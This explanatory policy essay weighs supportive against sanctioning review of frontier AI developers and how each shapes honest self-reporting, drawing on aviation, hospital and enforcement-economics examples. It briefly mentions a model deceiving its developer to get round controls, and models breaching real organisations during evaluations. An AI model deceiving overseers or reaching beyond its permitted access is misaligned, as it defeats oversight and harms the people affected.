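# Supportive and sanctioning review of AI developers, and what each does to honest reporting

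## Who reviews AI developers, and what counts as honest reporting

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Regulators, government institutes, nonprofit evaluators and hired auditors review these companies. They compare what a developer does with what a law, a technical standard or the developer's own commitments require, and any gap is a shortfall. Reviewers often cannot find a shortfall unless the developer tells them about it, so they depend on developers to report honestly. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) bases its advice to policymakers partly on the assumption that regulators have limited expertise and limited access to information.

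Suppose a reviewer learns that a developer released a model without running a safety test it had promised to run. The reviewer could lend the developer people or time to run the test now, or it could penalise the omission. Under SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, a large developer that breaks its own published safety framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, according to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff. Other developers will see how the reviewer responds, including any that may have skipped a test unnoticed and must decide whether to say so. Helping the first developer makes both skipping a test and admitting it look less risky to them, while fining it makes both look riskier.

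### Two ways to respond

Supportive review gives a developer advice, time or resources to correct a shortfall. Sanctioning review penalizes the shortfall, for example with a fine, a restriction, a bad public rating or the loss of a permission. The distinction doesn't depend on tone, so a courteous inspector who issues a fine is still doing sanctioning review.

The same institution can do both supportive and sanctioning review, so the terms describe what a reviewer does about a particular shortfall rather than types of institution. One example is the European Union's AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. In July 2025 the EU published a voluntary Code of Practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the Act. The Commission's *General FAQ*, written soon afterwards, committed the Office to supportive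 review. If a signatory had not implemented the whole code straight away, the Office would treat it as acting in good faith and help it to do so. A year later, the same office would be enforcing fines. As the Commission's power to fine these companies began in August 2026, an official promised them a "constructive dialogue", according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. That phrase describes how the Office will talk to companies, but leaves open what happens to one that admits to a gap.

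The same FAQ warns companies that have not joined the code to expect more requests for information. The extra requests are a burden, but not a sanction in the sense used here, because they are not a response to any shortfall.

Whether a review is supportive or sanctioning is a separate choice from whether it is confidential and whether it has legal force. For example, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how the Commission runs proceedings that can end in a fine, and it generally bars the Commission from disclosing the business secrets it obtains in them. Sanctioning review can therefore happen largely in private. A supportive reviewer could publish every fault it finds, along with the repair.

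A reviewer's legal powers also don't determine whether its review is supportive or sanctioning. The same regulation lets the Commission demand access to a model's source code and its weights (the learned numbers that make the model work), up to the level that the developer's own employees have. An official could use that access to find a fault and then help fix it, while a nonprofit with no legal powers can publish a failing grade that hurts the developer.

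Public ratings are hard to separate from sanctions. A reviewer that publishes failing grades is penalizing the companies that fail, whatever it calls the review. It could instead withhold a grade until the developer has had time to fix the problems, or publish only the names of companies that meet a standard and help the others meet it. Being left off such a list may still be a mild penalty.

### The older distinction: formative and summative evaluation

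People who evaluate school courses and social programmes have argued over a similar pair of ideas for nearly sixty years. Scriven (1972), in *Die Methodologie der Evaluation*, the German translation of a 1967 essay, distinguishes two roles for evaluation. Formative evaluation is meant to improve a programme while people are still developing it. For example, an evaluator might ask whether a new curriculum takes up too much class time, and the answer stays inside the institution writing the curriculum. Summative evaluation is a judgement of the finished product. It helps school officials decide whether the curriculum is enough better than the alternatives to justify the expense, and its results go to outsiders. Clinton and Hattie (2024), in *Revisiting and Expanding Scriven’s Fallacies About Formative and Summative Evaluation*, repeat the evaluator Bob Stake's analogy that the cook tasting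 the soup is formative and the guests tasting it is summative.

Scriven was arguing with Lee Cronbach, who held that evaluation does more good by improving a course still in development than by appraising one already on the market. Scriven thought both roles were necessary. His best counterexample was a set of successful but racist primary-school books from the late 1950s, which stayed in schools until they received a negative summative evaluation. He also objected to colleagues who tried to calm teachers' fear of evaluation by playing down its judging function, because this distorted the findings and led schools to keep bad books and weak teachers.

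According to Clinton and Hattie, Scriven attacked the belief that formative evaluation can be more informal than summative evaluation, because careless midcourse corrections send a project in the wrong direction. Scriven also thought that evaluators should warn project staff early of the verdict they were heading for. A supportive reviewer of an AI developer can likewise be blunt about what is wrong.

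The two pairs do not match exactly, because Scriven defined his by the purpose of the judgement and tied each purpose to an audience, whereas supportive and sanctioning review differ in what follows from a shortfall. Nobody loses anything when a summative evaluation finds nothing wrong. Evaluators also do not always control what follows. Patton (2008), in *Intended Uses of Findings*, describes an administrator who favoured a pilot programme and hoped for a good evaluation. The findings were unfavourable and the programme ended, with the evaluation accounting for about a third of that decision. The case comes from a study of 20 US federal health evaluations. None of the people interviewed had thought carefully, before the findings arrived, about how anyone would use them. The expected use of a report matters most to a developer deciding how much to tell a reviewer, so a promise of help is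 worth little if somebody else can use the same report against the developer.

An old remedy for that worry is to keep formative evaluation separate from grading. MESHGuides' *From formative evaluation to formative assessment* recounts that Benjamin Bloom, who brought formative evaluation into classroom testing, wrote in 1969 that it works much better this way. Scriven also advised using different people for the two jobs where possible, but his reason was that evaluators who come to identify with a project's goals easily lose the independence they need to judge it objectively.

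### Four steps of honest reporting

A developer that reports honestly looks for shortfalls, discloses the ones it finds, and describes them completely and accurately. Completeness and accuracy are easy to confuse. If a company skipped three tests and admits to skipping one, its report is accurate but incomplete. If it admits to skipping all three but blames a software fault when it chose to skip them to save time, its report covers every skipped test but is inaccurate about the cause.

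The steps should have separate names because a rule can strengthen one and weaken another. Under SB 53, a developer must report a critical safety incident to the California Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The fine for failing to report gives developers a reason to disclose the incidents they know about, but also some reason to avoid discovering them. California's legislators dealt with part of this problem. A model that deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls can count as a reportable incident, but Kodama and Chen note that the same behaviour does not count when it appears in a test designed to elicit deception. Developers can therefore test for deceptive behaviour without having to file a report each time they find some, though this means the state does not learn of those results through its incident reports.

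The EU's Code of Practice addresses the search for problems more directly. Signatories commit to giving their evaluation teams adequate staff, computing power and access to the model. The code recommends at least twenty business days of access before release. Signatories should also bring in independent external evaluators for most new frontier models.

New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 1, 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California gives them 15 days. After three days, the engineers may not know what went wrong, so a faster disclosure is likely to be vaguer or wrong. The Code of Practice requires reports in stages, so a company can disclose early and still have time to get the account right. The first report is due within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm, followed by updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved and a final report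 within 60 days of its resolution. The reports must cover the root cause and the chain of events.

Under the AI Act, as given in the European Commission's *Article 101*, a company can also be fined for intentionally or negligently answering a regulator with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The maximum fine is 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This gives companies a strong reason to be careful, and a cautious lawyer might conclude that it is safest to answer exactly what the regulator asked and volunteer nothing. Answers would then become more accurate, but developers would make fewer self-reports (disclosures of shortfalls before the reviewer finds them).

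The number of self-reports is not enough to show whether a regime is working. A rise could mean that developers have more shortfalls, are looking harder for them, or have become more willing to disclose them. To distinguish these, a reviewer needs an independent check on performance that the developer does not produce or control. The AI Office has begun to set up such checks. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes an anonymous inbox for insiders and a complaints channel for companies that build products on another developer's model and suspect that developer of breaking the rules. The Commission is also building secure environments in which to test advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

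### Disclosure to whom, and who answers for it

A developer can be frank with a reviewer and say almost nothing to the public. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish its safety framework on its website, but it sends the Office of Emergency Services its incident reports and regular summaries of the catastrophic risks it sees in its internal use of its models. A regime can therefore improve disclosure to one audience without improving disclosure to the other.

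Accountability means that someone must answer for a shortfall and bear consequences. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) treats transparency as something that can advance accountability, and calls for independent verification alongside it. But publishing a failure does not oblige anyone to answer for it. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic publicly disclosed that three of its Claude models had breached real organisations during cybersecurity evaluations, because misconfigured test environments had left them connected to the internet. Who, if anyone, would have to answer for the misconfiguration depended on who had the power to demand an answer. Conversely, a regulator can extract a binding commitment from a company over a fault that the public never hears about.

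### The reviewers in December 2026

The table lists who reviews frontier developers now. Several of these arrangements are new. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August, and the companies that signed a White House accord on AI safety in September have until 31 December to hire their external auditors.

| Reviewer | What it can see | Help it can give | Penalty it can impose |
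|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators admitted by consent, such as the nonprofit METR | What the developer agrees to show | Test results and technical advice | None in law; a critical report, where the agreement allows one |
| Government AI institutes, such as the UK's | Mostly what developers share voluntarily | Testing and technical advice | Generally none of their own |
| EU AI Office, acting for the Commission | Documents, source code, model weights; tips from insiders and business customers | Structured dialogue; help in following the Code of Practice | Fines up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; restriction, withdrawal or recall of a model |
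| US states (California; New York from January 2027) | Published frameworks and incident reports; in California, also summaries of internal risk assessments | Little; the laws mainly require disclosure | In California, up to $1 million per violation |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency | Documents and testimony that it demands | General guidance to businesses | Orders to change conduct; civil penalties for breaking them |
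| Auditors hired under the White House accord | What the company opens to them | Findings on which controls fail | None; they report to a committee of the company's board |
| Public scorecards | Published documents and answers that companies volunteer | Criteria and recommendations | A bad public rating |

The hired auditors are the hardest to classify as supportive or sanctioning. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that they assess whether a company's safety controls work, and that the board committee is then supposed to make sure the company fixes what they find. That makes the scheme supportive review, with no regulator or public audience. The accord appoints no common auditor and prescribes no single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The pledges are voluntary, and *White House says AI labs will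 hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) notes that the auditors have no deadline.

The AI Office has by far the widest legal right to look inside a model, but it needs staff to use that right. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the unit that oversees the riskiest models as small, and cites a recommendation from the group Pour Demain that the Office have at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Understaffing limits the Office's ability to help developers at least as much as its ability to penalize them, because working through a failed test with a developer takes skilled people many hours.

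The fines in the last column may also be a poor guide to what companies fear. Edwin Weijdema, a technology executive at the software company Veeam, told Help Net Security that he expects corrective orders to outnumber major fines in the first year of EU enforcement, and that an order to stop using a system until its owner can prove compliance could hurt more than a one-time payment. Corrective orders can fit either definition. An order that gives a developer a month to run the missing test, with no other penalty, is close to support. If the developer must also take the model off the market for that month, the order is a sanction, and probably a severe one.

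## The case for supportive review

The case for supportive review starts with reviewers' dependence on what developers tell them. A developer that expects to lose a month of sales over a missing test has a reason not to report the omission, so fear of penalties can deprive reviewers of information. Supporters also argue that many shortfalls happen because an organisation could not do what a rule required or did not understand the rule, and that a fine fixes neither problem.

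Fear of sanctions can do harm before there is anything to report. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, warn that a legal duty to disclose safety tests may deter some developers from testing rigorously. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, describes how companies and their insurers sometimes prefer lawyers to safety engineers after an incident, and bury the investigators' findings to avoid creating evidence of negligence. The evidence comes from cyber insurance, but AI companies would face much the same incentive.

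### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

The best-known working example of the supportive approach is the US Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which collects reports of mistakes and hazards from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew. It grew out of the crash of TWA Flight 514, which hit a mountaintop on its approach to Dulles Airport near Washington on 1 December 1974, killing all 92 people aboard. The crew had misunderstood a clearance and descended too early. Six weeks before, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines (NASA, *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies*, 2026).

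The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can fine pilots and suspend their certificates, started its own reporting programme in 1975 and got almost nothing from it. Eisenbraun (1980), in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, attributes this partly to distrust. Pilots and controllers believed that the FAA had manipulated or left out data they had contributed to its earlier study of near misses. In April 1976 the FAA therefore brought in NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, to receive the reports.

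The procedure today, according to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) and NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, runs as follows:

1. Someone who has made or seen an error sends a report to NASA, on paper or online. The sender's name and contact details go on a separate identification strip.
2. Two NASA analysts screen the report within five working days. If it describes a crime or an accident, NASA passes it on, names included, to the FAA and to either the Justice Department or the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents.
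3. With any other report, an analyst may phone the sender to clear up details. NASA then returns the strip, stamped with the date, as the sender's receipt and keeps no copy.
4. Analysts delete anything else that could identify the people involved. They code the more informative reports for a public database, and NASA destroys the originals.
5. When a report describes a continuing hazard, NASA sends an alert, without names, to whoever has the authority to fix it. NASA cannot order a correction itself.

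The FAA promises not to ask for these reports or use them in enforcement, except those about crimes and accidents. If it learns of a violation in some other way, for example from a controller who saw it, a pilot who can produce the stamped strip escapes the fine or suspension under four conditions. The violation must have been inadvertent. It must not have involved a crime, an accident or a sign that the pilot is unqualified. The FAA must not have found the pilot in violation during the previous five years. And the pilot must have sent the report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when they knew or should have known about it. Even then, the FAA can still make a formal finding of violation.

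The system's designers had expected about 2,000 reports a year and received more than 5,000. By April 2026 the total had passed 2.3 million. About 70% of the early reports concerned human error, and a NASA official told Congress that people often reported mistakes they would not tell anyone else about.

Some reports led directly to safety changes. One night in the 1970s, a controller near Las Vegas cleared a pilot to descend to 3,500 feet. The pilot had to ask at least three times before learning that the minimum safe altitude there was 4,800 feet. NASA had already received a similar report, so it alerted the FAA, which changed the procedure. NASA also says the reports contributed considerably to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars pilots from non-essential activity during critical phases of flight.

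The effect on flight safety is harder to measure. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* carries a notice that NASA does not verify or validate reports, and NASA accepts that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented. In 1979 Langhorne Bond, then head of the FAA, was trying to abolish the waiver, and he told Congress that the FAA already knew about most of the problems in the reports. The witnesses who praised the waiver mostly led associations whose members it protected, so neither side's testimony is strong evidence by itself.

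The evidence that protection affects whether people report is somewhat better. The FAA ran a near-miss reporting scheme from 1968 to 1971. It withdrew immunity after about a year, reports fell dramatically, and the agency abandoned the scheme. When NASA's system began, the volume of reports rose about tenfold. Eisenbraun treats this as apparent confirmation that immunity was critical. But the FAA's failed programme of 1975 seems to have offered a waiver too. The big change in 1976 was that NASA received the reports instead of the FAA, so trust in the recipient probably explains much of the increase.

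The waiver was also much broader at first than it is now. A timely report from anybody protected everyone involved, and the FAA dropped its investigation. Bond complained that this had blocked 116 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, while the agency completed 324. The congressman who oversaw the FAA replied that the agency's own administrative failures explained more than a quarter of the blocked cases. Bond also cited an airline that gave its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have come close to a violation. In 1979 the FAA narrowed the waiver to people who filed a report themselves and had no earlier violation on record since the programme began.

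The reporting system kept working after it lost a large part of its immunity, and NASA received 106,087 reports in 2023. Some of the growth may be duplication, since each crew member now has to file their own report to qualify. Still, the system's survival suggests that pilots can be candid without a guarantee that nobody will be penalized.

### Why better hospital units recorded more drug errors

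Counting reports doesn't show whether a high count is good news. Amy Edmondson, who studies how organisations learn, ran into this problem in a 1996 study of eight units in two urban teaching hospitals. Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* summarises the study in detail. For six months, trained investigators counted drug errors in each unit, using daily reviews of patients' charts, daily visits and confidential written reports from staff. In a separate survey, 159 of 289 nurses, doctors and pharmacists answered questions about how well their unit worked.

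The better-led units had more detected errors, although Edmondson had expected them to have fewer. The rate ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per thousand patient days, and it rose with the staff's ratings of their nurse manager's coaching (a rank correlation of 0.74, where 1 would mean that the two measures ranked the units in the same order). It also rose with their ratings of the unit's performance (0.76) and working relationships (0.74).

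Edmondson's explanation is that a detected error rate depends both on how many errors people make and on how willing they are to report them. Several other results fit this reading:

- Errors that the investigators knew of only from voluntary reports had a correlation of 0.79 with coaching. For errors that also turned up in the charts, the correlation was 0.31, which was not statistically significant.
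- Harmful drug reactions that did not involve human error showed no relationship with how well staff rated the unit. If the well-led units had simply been treating sicker patients, one might expect more of these reactions there too.
- A second researcher, who had seen neither the error counts nor the survey, observed the units and ranked them by how openly staff discussed mistakes. The ranking closely matched the error rates, with one unit out of place.

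Interviews showed what staff in the more closed units feared. One nurse who had made an error told the researchers, "I was made to feel like a two-year-old who had been bad", according to Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* (2001).

Eight units is a very small sample, and Edmondson acknowledges that the data cannot separate errors made from errors detected, so the open units might have made more mistakes or fewer. The most direct survey question, about whether the unit held mistakes against people, had a correlation of only 0.44 with the error rate, short of the study's threshold for significance. Even so, the study shows that a hospital that punished the units with the most recorded errors might well have punished the most candid ones. A regulator that ranked AI developers by the number of incidents they reported would run the same risk.

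### Shortfalls that nobody intended

Supporters also doubt that penalties fix much once a shortfall is known. In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) make this argument about treaties, which they think states seldom break deliberately. More often, they argue, the treaty's language is ambiguous, the state lacks the capacity to do what it promised, or the social and economic changes the treaty demands take time.

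One of their examples is a promise to cut sulphur dioxide emissions by 30%. Power stations and motorists produce the gas, so a government that signs the treaty must pass a law, write detailed regulations, and find the money and scientific staff to enforce them. Even a sincere government can fail at any of these. Sanctions against such a state are expensive and hard to organise, and they may not work, which is why other states rarely use them. *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, Downs's critique of this "managerial school", summarises its position as the view that formal enforcement provisions are almost irrelevant.

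Chayes and Chayes write that nobody can verify the general level of compliance with treaties, and that they assume a tendency to comply because doing so helps them work out how to improve compliance. One of their cases shows how a state can exploit ambiguity. The 1972 treaty limiting missile defences required certain radars to be on the periphery of a country's territory. The Soviet Union placed some as far as 400 kilometres from its border, arguably within the rule, and the United States did not react. Some observers thought this silence encouraged the Soviet Union to build its next radar, at Krasnoyarsk, some 700 kilometres from the nearest border.

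The three causes apply unevenly to frontier developers. The EU AI Office allows for time by promising to help companies that are still implementing the Code of Practice. Lack of capacity is less plausible for companies this rich, except where a rule requires a kind of test that nobody yet knows how to do well. Ambiguity is a weak excuse under California's SB 53, at least for the duty to follow a published safety framework, because the developer wrote the framework itself.

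Cronbach preferred to evaluate courses while they were still in development. A final verdict comes too late to improve what pupils have already been taught. Likewise, it is more useful for an AI developer to learn of a problem during testing, before release, than from a penalty decision a year later.

Supportive reviewers have to share what they learn, though. The airline whose crew narrowly missed the mountain in 1974 learned from the mistake, but the lesson stayed inside that company, and TWA's crew died as a result. A reviewer that helped one developer repair a fault and told nobody else would leave other developers as uninformed as TWA was.

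### Proposals for AI developers

In a 2024 paper, Kolt, Anderljung and researchers from universities, policy institutes and Google DeepMind propose ways to support reporting by AI developers. For a regulated system, they propose a safe harbour that would protect companies from legal liability arising from what they report, and public funding for officials who could help developers make disclosures. For a voluntary system, they propose removing names from potentially damaging reports before other developers and outside experts see them, though suitably secure government bodies would still see the names. Only developers that contributed reports would receive other companies' reports. The paper also recommends legal sanctions for negligent or deliberate misreporting, so developers that lie about a problem would not be protected.

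Later proposals differ mainly in what they offer a company in return for candour. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes lighter penalties or immunity for a company that finds a violation through systematic auditing, discloses it promptly and corrects it, with exclusions for some serious or bad-faith cases. The US Environmental Protection Agency's Audit Policy offers polluters similar terms.

Other authors put more weight on confidentiality. Bommasani and colleagues, in their 2025 report for California, cite ASRS as an example of how confidential reporting can encourage people to come forward. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends voluntary, anonymised reports to a government-run database. In return, companies would receive trend analyses and best-practice bulletins. The paper opposes blanket immunity for any company that obtains a certificate, arguing that this would be a crude substitute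 for liability insurance.

A law can require reports and still protect those who make them. *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (2025) proposes that India require telecom companies to report high-risk AI incidents, and that it protect good-faith reports from liability. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) cites a 2014 EU aviation regulation that makes reporting mandatory, removes names and avoids punishing the reporter. The paper suggests a similar approach for Article 73 of the AI Act, which obliges providers to report serious incidents. *Beyond Training* (2026) takes up Chatzipanagiotis's proposal to separate AI incident reports from liability, as aviation does, and to create independent authorities to investigate them. The paper warns that without separate institutions, operators tend to suppress reports or regulators tend to politicise them.

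### From pilots to companies

Much of the case for supportive review borrows from aviation, where NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) collects reports from individuals. Airline and air taxi pilots sent 4,695 of the 8,846 reports it received in February 2026. With that many reporters, deleting a name usually hides the person. But there are only a handful of frontier developers, and Kolt and colleagues concede that a reader may be able to identify the company that wrote a report from the tests it describes.

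The ASRS waiver for pilots also covers only inadvertent violations, so a developer that chose to skip a promised safety test to save time would not qualify under the same rule. A misconfigured test environment, like the one Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, is much closer to the kind of mistake a pilot reports.

Inside a company, bad news has to get from an engineer to a manager, and probably past a lawyer, before any reviewer hears it. Edmondson's evidence covers the early part of that route, since the nurses feared their own managers rather than a regulator. A gentle regulator would do little for an engineer whose manager punishes bad news. ASRS is also weaker evidence of self-reporting than its totals suggest. Bond told Congress that observers or third parties had reported six in ten of the incidents involving human error.

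The ASRS waiver is also hard to copy because it depends on the FAA's power to punish. AOPA, an association of US aircraft owners and pilots, tells its members that pilots often file reports to obtain the waiver. If the FAA could not suspend a certificate, it would have nothing to waive. A nonprofit evaluator that works by a developer's consent is in roughly that position, whereas California can fine developers and so could offer to waive a fine. Pilots also have reason to report quickly, because a controller or another crew may have seen the error and the waiver requires filing within 10 days. A developer that skips a test in its own offices has fewer witnesses. Without some independent way of detecting shortfalls, a waiver for developers would therefore lack much of the pressure that leads pilots to use theirs.

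Supporters can fairly reply that only about 3% of ASRS reports in the late 1970s concerned matters the FAA was pursuing, so most people who filed were not facing a penalty and presumably wanted the hazard fixed. But many of them may not have known whether they had broken a rule. Eisenbraun thought the number of reports might drop dramatically without immunity, because people in doubt would keep quiet.

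## The case for sanctioning review

The case for sanctioning review rests on the power to impose penalties, which is also what makes the FAA's waiver worth having. The argument is that a developer that has skipped a promised safety test will admit it when it would lose more by keeping quiet than by speaking up. If nobody can impose a penalty, the developer may lose nothing by keeping quiet.

### What a penalty is worth before anyone pays it

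The underlying theory comes from the economist Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968). Becker assumed that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from putting the same time and resources into something else. On this view, offenders have the same basic motives as everyone else but stand to gain and lose different amounts. A regulator can therefore reduce offences by catching more offenders or punishing them more severely. For a company that is indifferent to risk, a 10% chance of a $50 million fine is as bad as a certain loss of $5 million.

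In Becker's theory, offenders who dislike risk respond more to a given percentage increase in punishment than to the same percentage increase in the chance of conviction. Judges often say that certainty of punishment deters more than severity, but in the theory this holds only for offenders who like risk. If the managers of AI companies dislike risk, a reviewer with few investigators could compensate with larger fines. This is tempting because investigators cost money, while a fine mostly transfers it from the offender to the public.

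Becker wanted to minimise the combined cost of offences, of catching offenders and of punishing them. He did not aim to stop every offence, because beyond some point catching more offenders costs more than it saves.

### Why a violator would confess

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, showed how confessions could make enforcement cheaper. In their model, violators report themselves if the penalty for confessing is no higher than the penalty they expect if they stay silent. The economist Arun Malik had analysed self-reporting independently a year earlier.

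In an invented example, a regulator inspects one in ten of 1,000 factories at random and fines each polluter it finds $1 million. Three hundred factories pollute, and each faces an expected fine of $100,000. The regulator then offers to charge $100,000, or slightly less, to any factory that admits before an inspection that it pollutes. All 300 accept. The regulator now inspects one in ten of the other 700, so it carries out 70 inspections instead of 100. Polluting still costs about $100,000, so factories have hardly more reason to pollute than before.

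The discount for confessing is 90% here because the chance of detection is 10%. Violations that are harder to detect need a bigger discount. Kaplow and Shavell thought real discounts were often too small given how rarely violators were caught, which would help explain why many keep quiet. Others may keep quiet because they underestimate the penalty or don't know they have broken a rule. The discount should shrink as evidence builds, since a suspect who confesses after the police have built most of the case saves them little work.

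Kaplow and Shavell also considered offences of differing seriousness. In this case, the regulator keeps examining people who confess to minor offences, because they might be hiding major ones, and exempts only those who confess to the most serious offences. A reviewer of AI developers would likewise have to keep checking a company that admitted to skipping one test, in case it had skipped three.

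### Adding help to the calculation

Kaplow and Shavell's basic model includes only one cost of reporting, the reduced penalty. An AI developer may also have to delay a release, spend staff time on repairs and put up with bad publicity. On the other side, a supportive reviewer may give it something useful. Four quantities then matter:

- *r* is everything that reporting costs the developer, including any reduced penalty
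- *h* is the value of the help it receives for reporting
- *p* is the chance that the reviewer discovers a concealed shortfall
- *F* is the penalty if that happens

Reporting costs the developer *r* − *h* overall, and concealment costs it *pF* on average. A developer that picks the cheaper option will report if

*r* − *h* < *pF*

The numbers in this table are invented. The chance of discovery is 10%, and the penalty for concealment, where there is one, is $50 million.

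| What the reviewer offers | Net cost of reporting | Expected cost of concealing | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A penalty and no help | $8m | $5m | Conceal |
| A penalty and help worth $4m | $8m − $4m = $4m | $5m | Report |
| Help worth $4m and no penalty | $6m − $4m = $2m | $0 | Conceal |

The cost of reporting falls from $8 million to $6 million in the last row because that row has no penalties, and $2 million of the original cost was a reduced fine. Help alone would work only if it were worth more than the remaining $6 million. Help can be enough when the reporter has little to lose, as is probably true of a pilot who fills in a confidential form and wants a hazard fixed.

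Leniency alone also fails with these numbers. Even if the reviewer waived the reduced fine, reporting would cost $6 million and concealing would cost $5 million. The reviewer would also have to offer some help or raise the chance of discovery above 12%.

However, help also weakens deterrence. Without help, a developer with a shortfall expected to lose $5 million by concealing it. With help worth $4 million, it loses only $4 million by reporting, so developers have slightly less reason to avoid shortfalls. Help worth just over $3 million would also have led the developer to report, while leaving deterrence almost intact.

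If a regulator raised the fine for every shortfall, admitted or not, silence would become more attractive, because a developer would pay the whole increase if it reported but only a tenth of it, on average, if it did not. Livernois and McKenna (1996), in *Truth or Consequences?*, found a related effect in pollution control. When companies have to report on themselves, lower fines for non-compliance can increase compliance under plausible conditions. They offered this as an explanation for why a surprisingly large share of firms met pollution standards despite low expected penalties. The case for sanctions is therefore much stronger when the penalty is for hiding a shortfall than when it is for the shortfall itself.

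### Making ignorance expensive

Fines can discourage developers from testing, because a developer that never ran a test has nothing to report. The Coors Brewing Company carried out a costly environmental review of its brewery in Golden, Colorado, and discovered that spilled beer was causing illegal ethanol emissions. Colorado then used the company's disclosure to seek more than $1 million in fines, although the state would never have known about the emissions without the review.

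*Environmental Self-Auditing* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2000) uses this case to introduce the general problem that companies have too little incentive to investigate themselves. Investigating leaves a paper trail, so the regulator is more likely to catch any violation the company finds and doesn't fix. The benefit of investigating is also too small, because a company that finds and fixes a problem avoids only the fine it would have expected had it not investigated. That expected fine is small because violations are harder to detect at a company that hasn't investigated.

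The earlier invented example can also include the developer's decision whether to test for a shortfall. Suppose the test costs $1 million and has a 50% chance of revealing a shortfall, which the developer would then report at a net cost of $4 million. Testing costs $1 million + 0.5 × $4 million = $3 million on average. If the developer doesn't test, the reviewer has a 10% chance of discovering any shortfall and imposing a penalty. With a $20 million penalty, not testing costs an average of 0.5 × 0.1 × $20 million = $1 million, so the developer skips the test. With an $80 million penalty, not testing costs $4 million, so the developer runs it. The break-even penalty is $60 million.

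Pfaff and Sanchirico's basic remedy works the same way. The regulator fines a company more for a violation if the company did not investigate. A company that did investigate avoids the surcharge, whether or not it fixed or disclosed what it found. In their example, the regulator detects 30% of violations at companies that investigate and 15% at companies that don't. For the average fine per violation to equal the harm, the fine has to be about 3.3 times the harm for the first group and 6.7 times for the second. If skipping the test likewise halved the AI developer's chance of being discovered, the break-even penalty would double to $120 million, and an $80 million penalty would no longer be enough.

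The regulator usually can't see whether a company has investigated, so Pfaff and Sanchirico propose three signs it could use instead. One is how it caught the violation. Companies that investigate produce documents, so a violation that comes to light through a revealing document probably belongs to a company that looked. They suppose that such documents feature in 70% of detections at companies that investigated and 20% at the others. Fines of four-thirds of the harm with a document and eight times the harm without one would then give both kinds of company the same average fine. (The article prints the lower figure as one-third, but the sums work only with four-thirds.)

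Disclosure is another sign that a company has looked for violations, because it cannot truthfully report what it has not looked for. But a company might confess to minor violations, or even invent a moderate one, in the hope that the regulator would stop looking for the serious ones. The remaining option is an extra fine for any harm that the company would have found worth fixing if it had known. This punishes ignorance, whereas criminal law usually treats a company more harshly if it knew.

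Reviewers of AI developers may find it easier than environmental regulators do to check whether a company has investigated. A developer that publishes a safety framework has often stated which tests it will run, so a reviewer with access to its records can check whether the results exist. It is harder to check whether the developer made a serious effort to find problems. Pfaff and Sanchirico assume for simplicity that a company either investigates or doesn't, and that investigation always reveals the truth, but a weak test of a model's ability to help with a cyberattack could satisfy the rule and find nothing.

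They also doubt that self-reporting saves as much enforcement effort as its advocates hope. A regulator has to keep its inspectors ready, or companies will stop believing the threat of inspection. Some companies will still reasonably decide not to look for problems, and since they will have nothing to disclose, the regulator must keep auditing them at random.

### Good compliance with easy rules

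Scholars who share Chayes and Chayes's doubts about sanctions point out that states mostly keep their treaties even though hardly anyone enforces them. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, find that record interesting but doubt that it shows enforcement is unnecessary.

States choose which treaties to sign, and Downs and colleagues argue that most treaties ask for only modest changes from what the states would have done anyway. Cheating on such a treaty gains a state very little, so other states seldom need to punish it. Downs and colleagues illustrate this with an imagined school board member who has cut funding for music, so that her district's orchestras rehearse 75% less. She attends fifteen concerts there and fifteen in a neighbouring district that kept its funding, and hears about as few mistakes in one as in the other.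 She concludes that rehearsals make no difference, but her orchestras may have switched to easier music.

In a simple model, two countries each have tariffs of 100%. If they agree to cut their tariffs by 5%, each can deter the other from cheating by threatening to suspend cooperation for two periods after any violation. Deeper cuts make cheating more profitable, so they need longer punishments. Under the model's assumptions, even the threat of ending cooperation permanently can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

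California's SB 53 lets developers write the safety frameworks they must follow. Even if they followed those frameworks perfectly, that would be little evidence of whether they would comply with a rule that delayed a profitable model by several months.

Chayes and Chayes argued that a high chance of discovery deters states from cheating on treaties even without sanctions, because it reduces what they can expect to gain. This argument seems weaker for AI developers, because a company that skips a test to release a model early has already gained time before anyone finds out.

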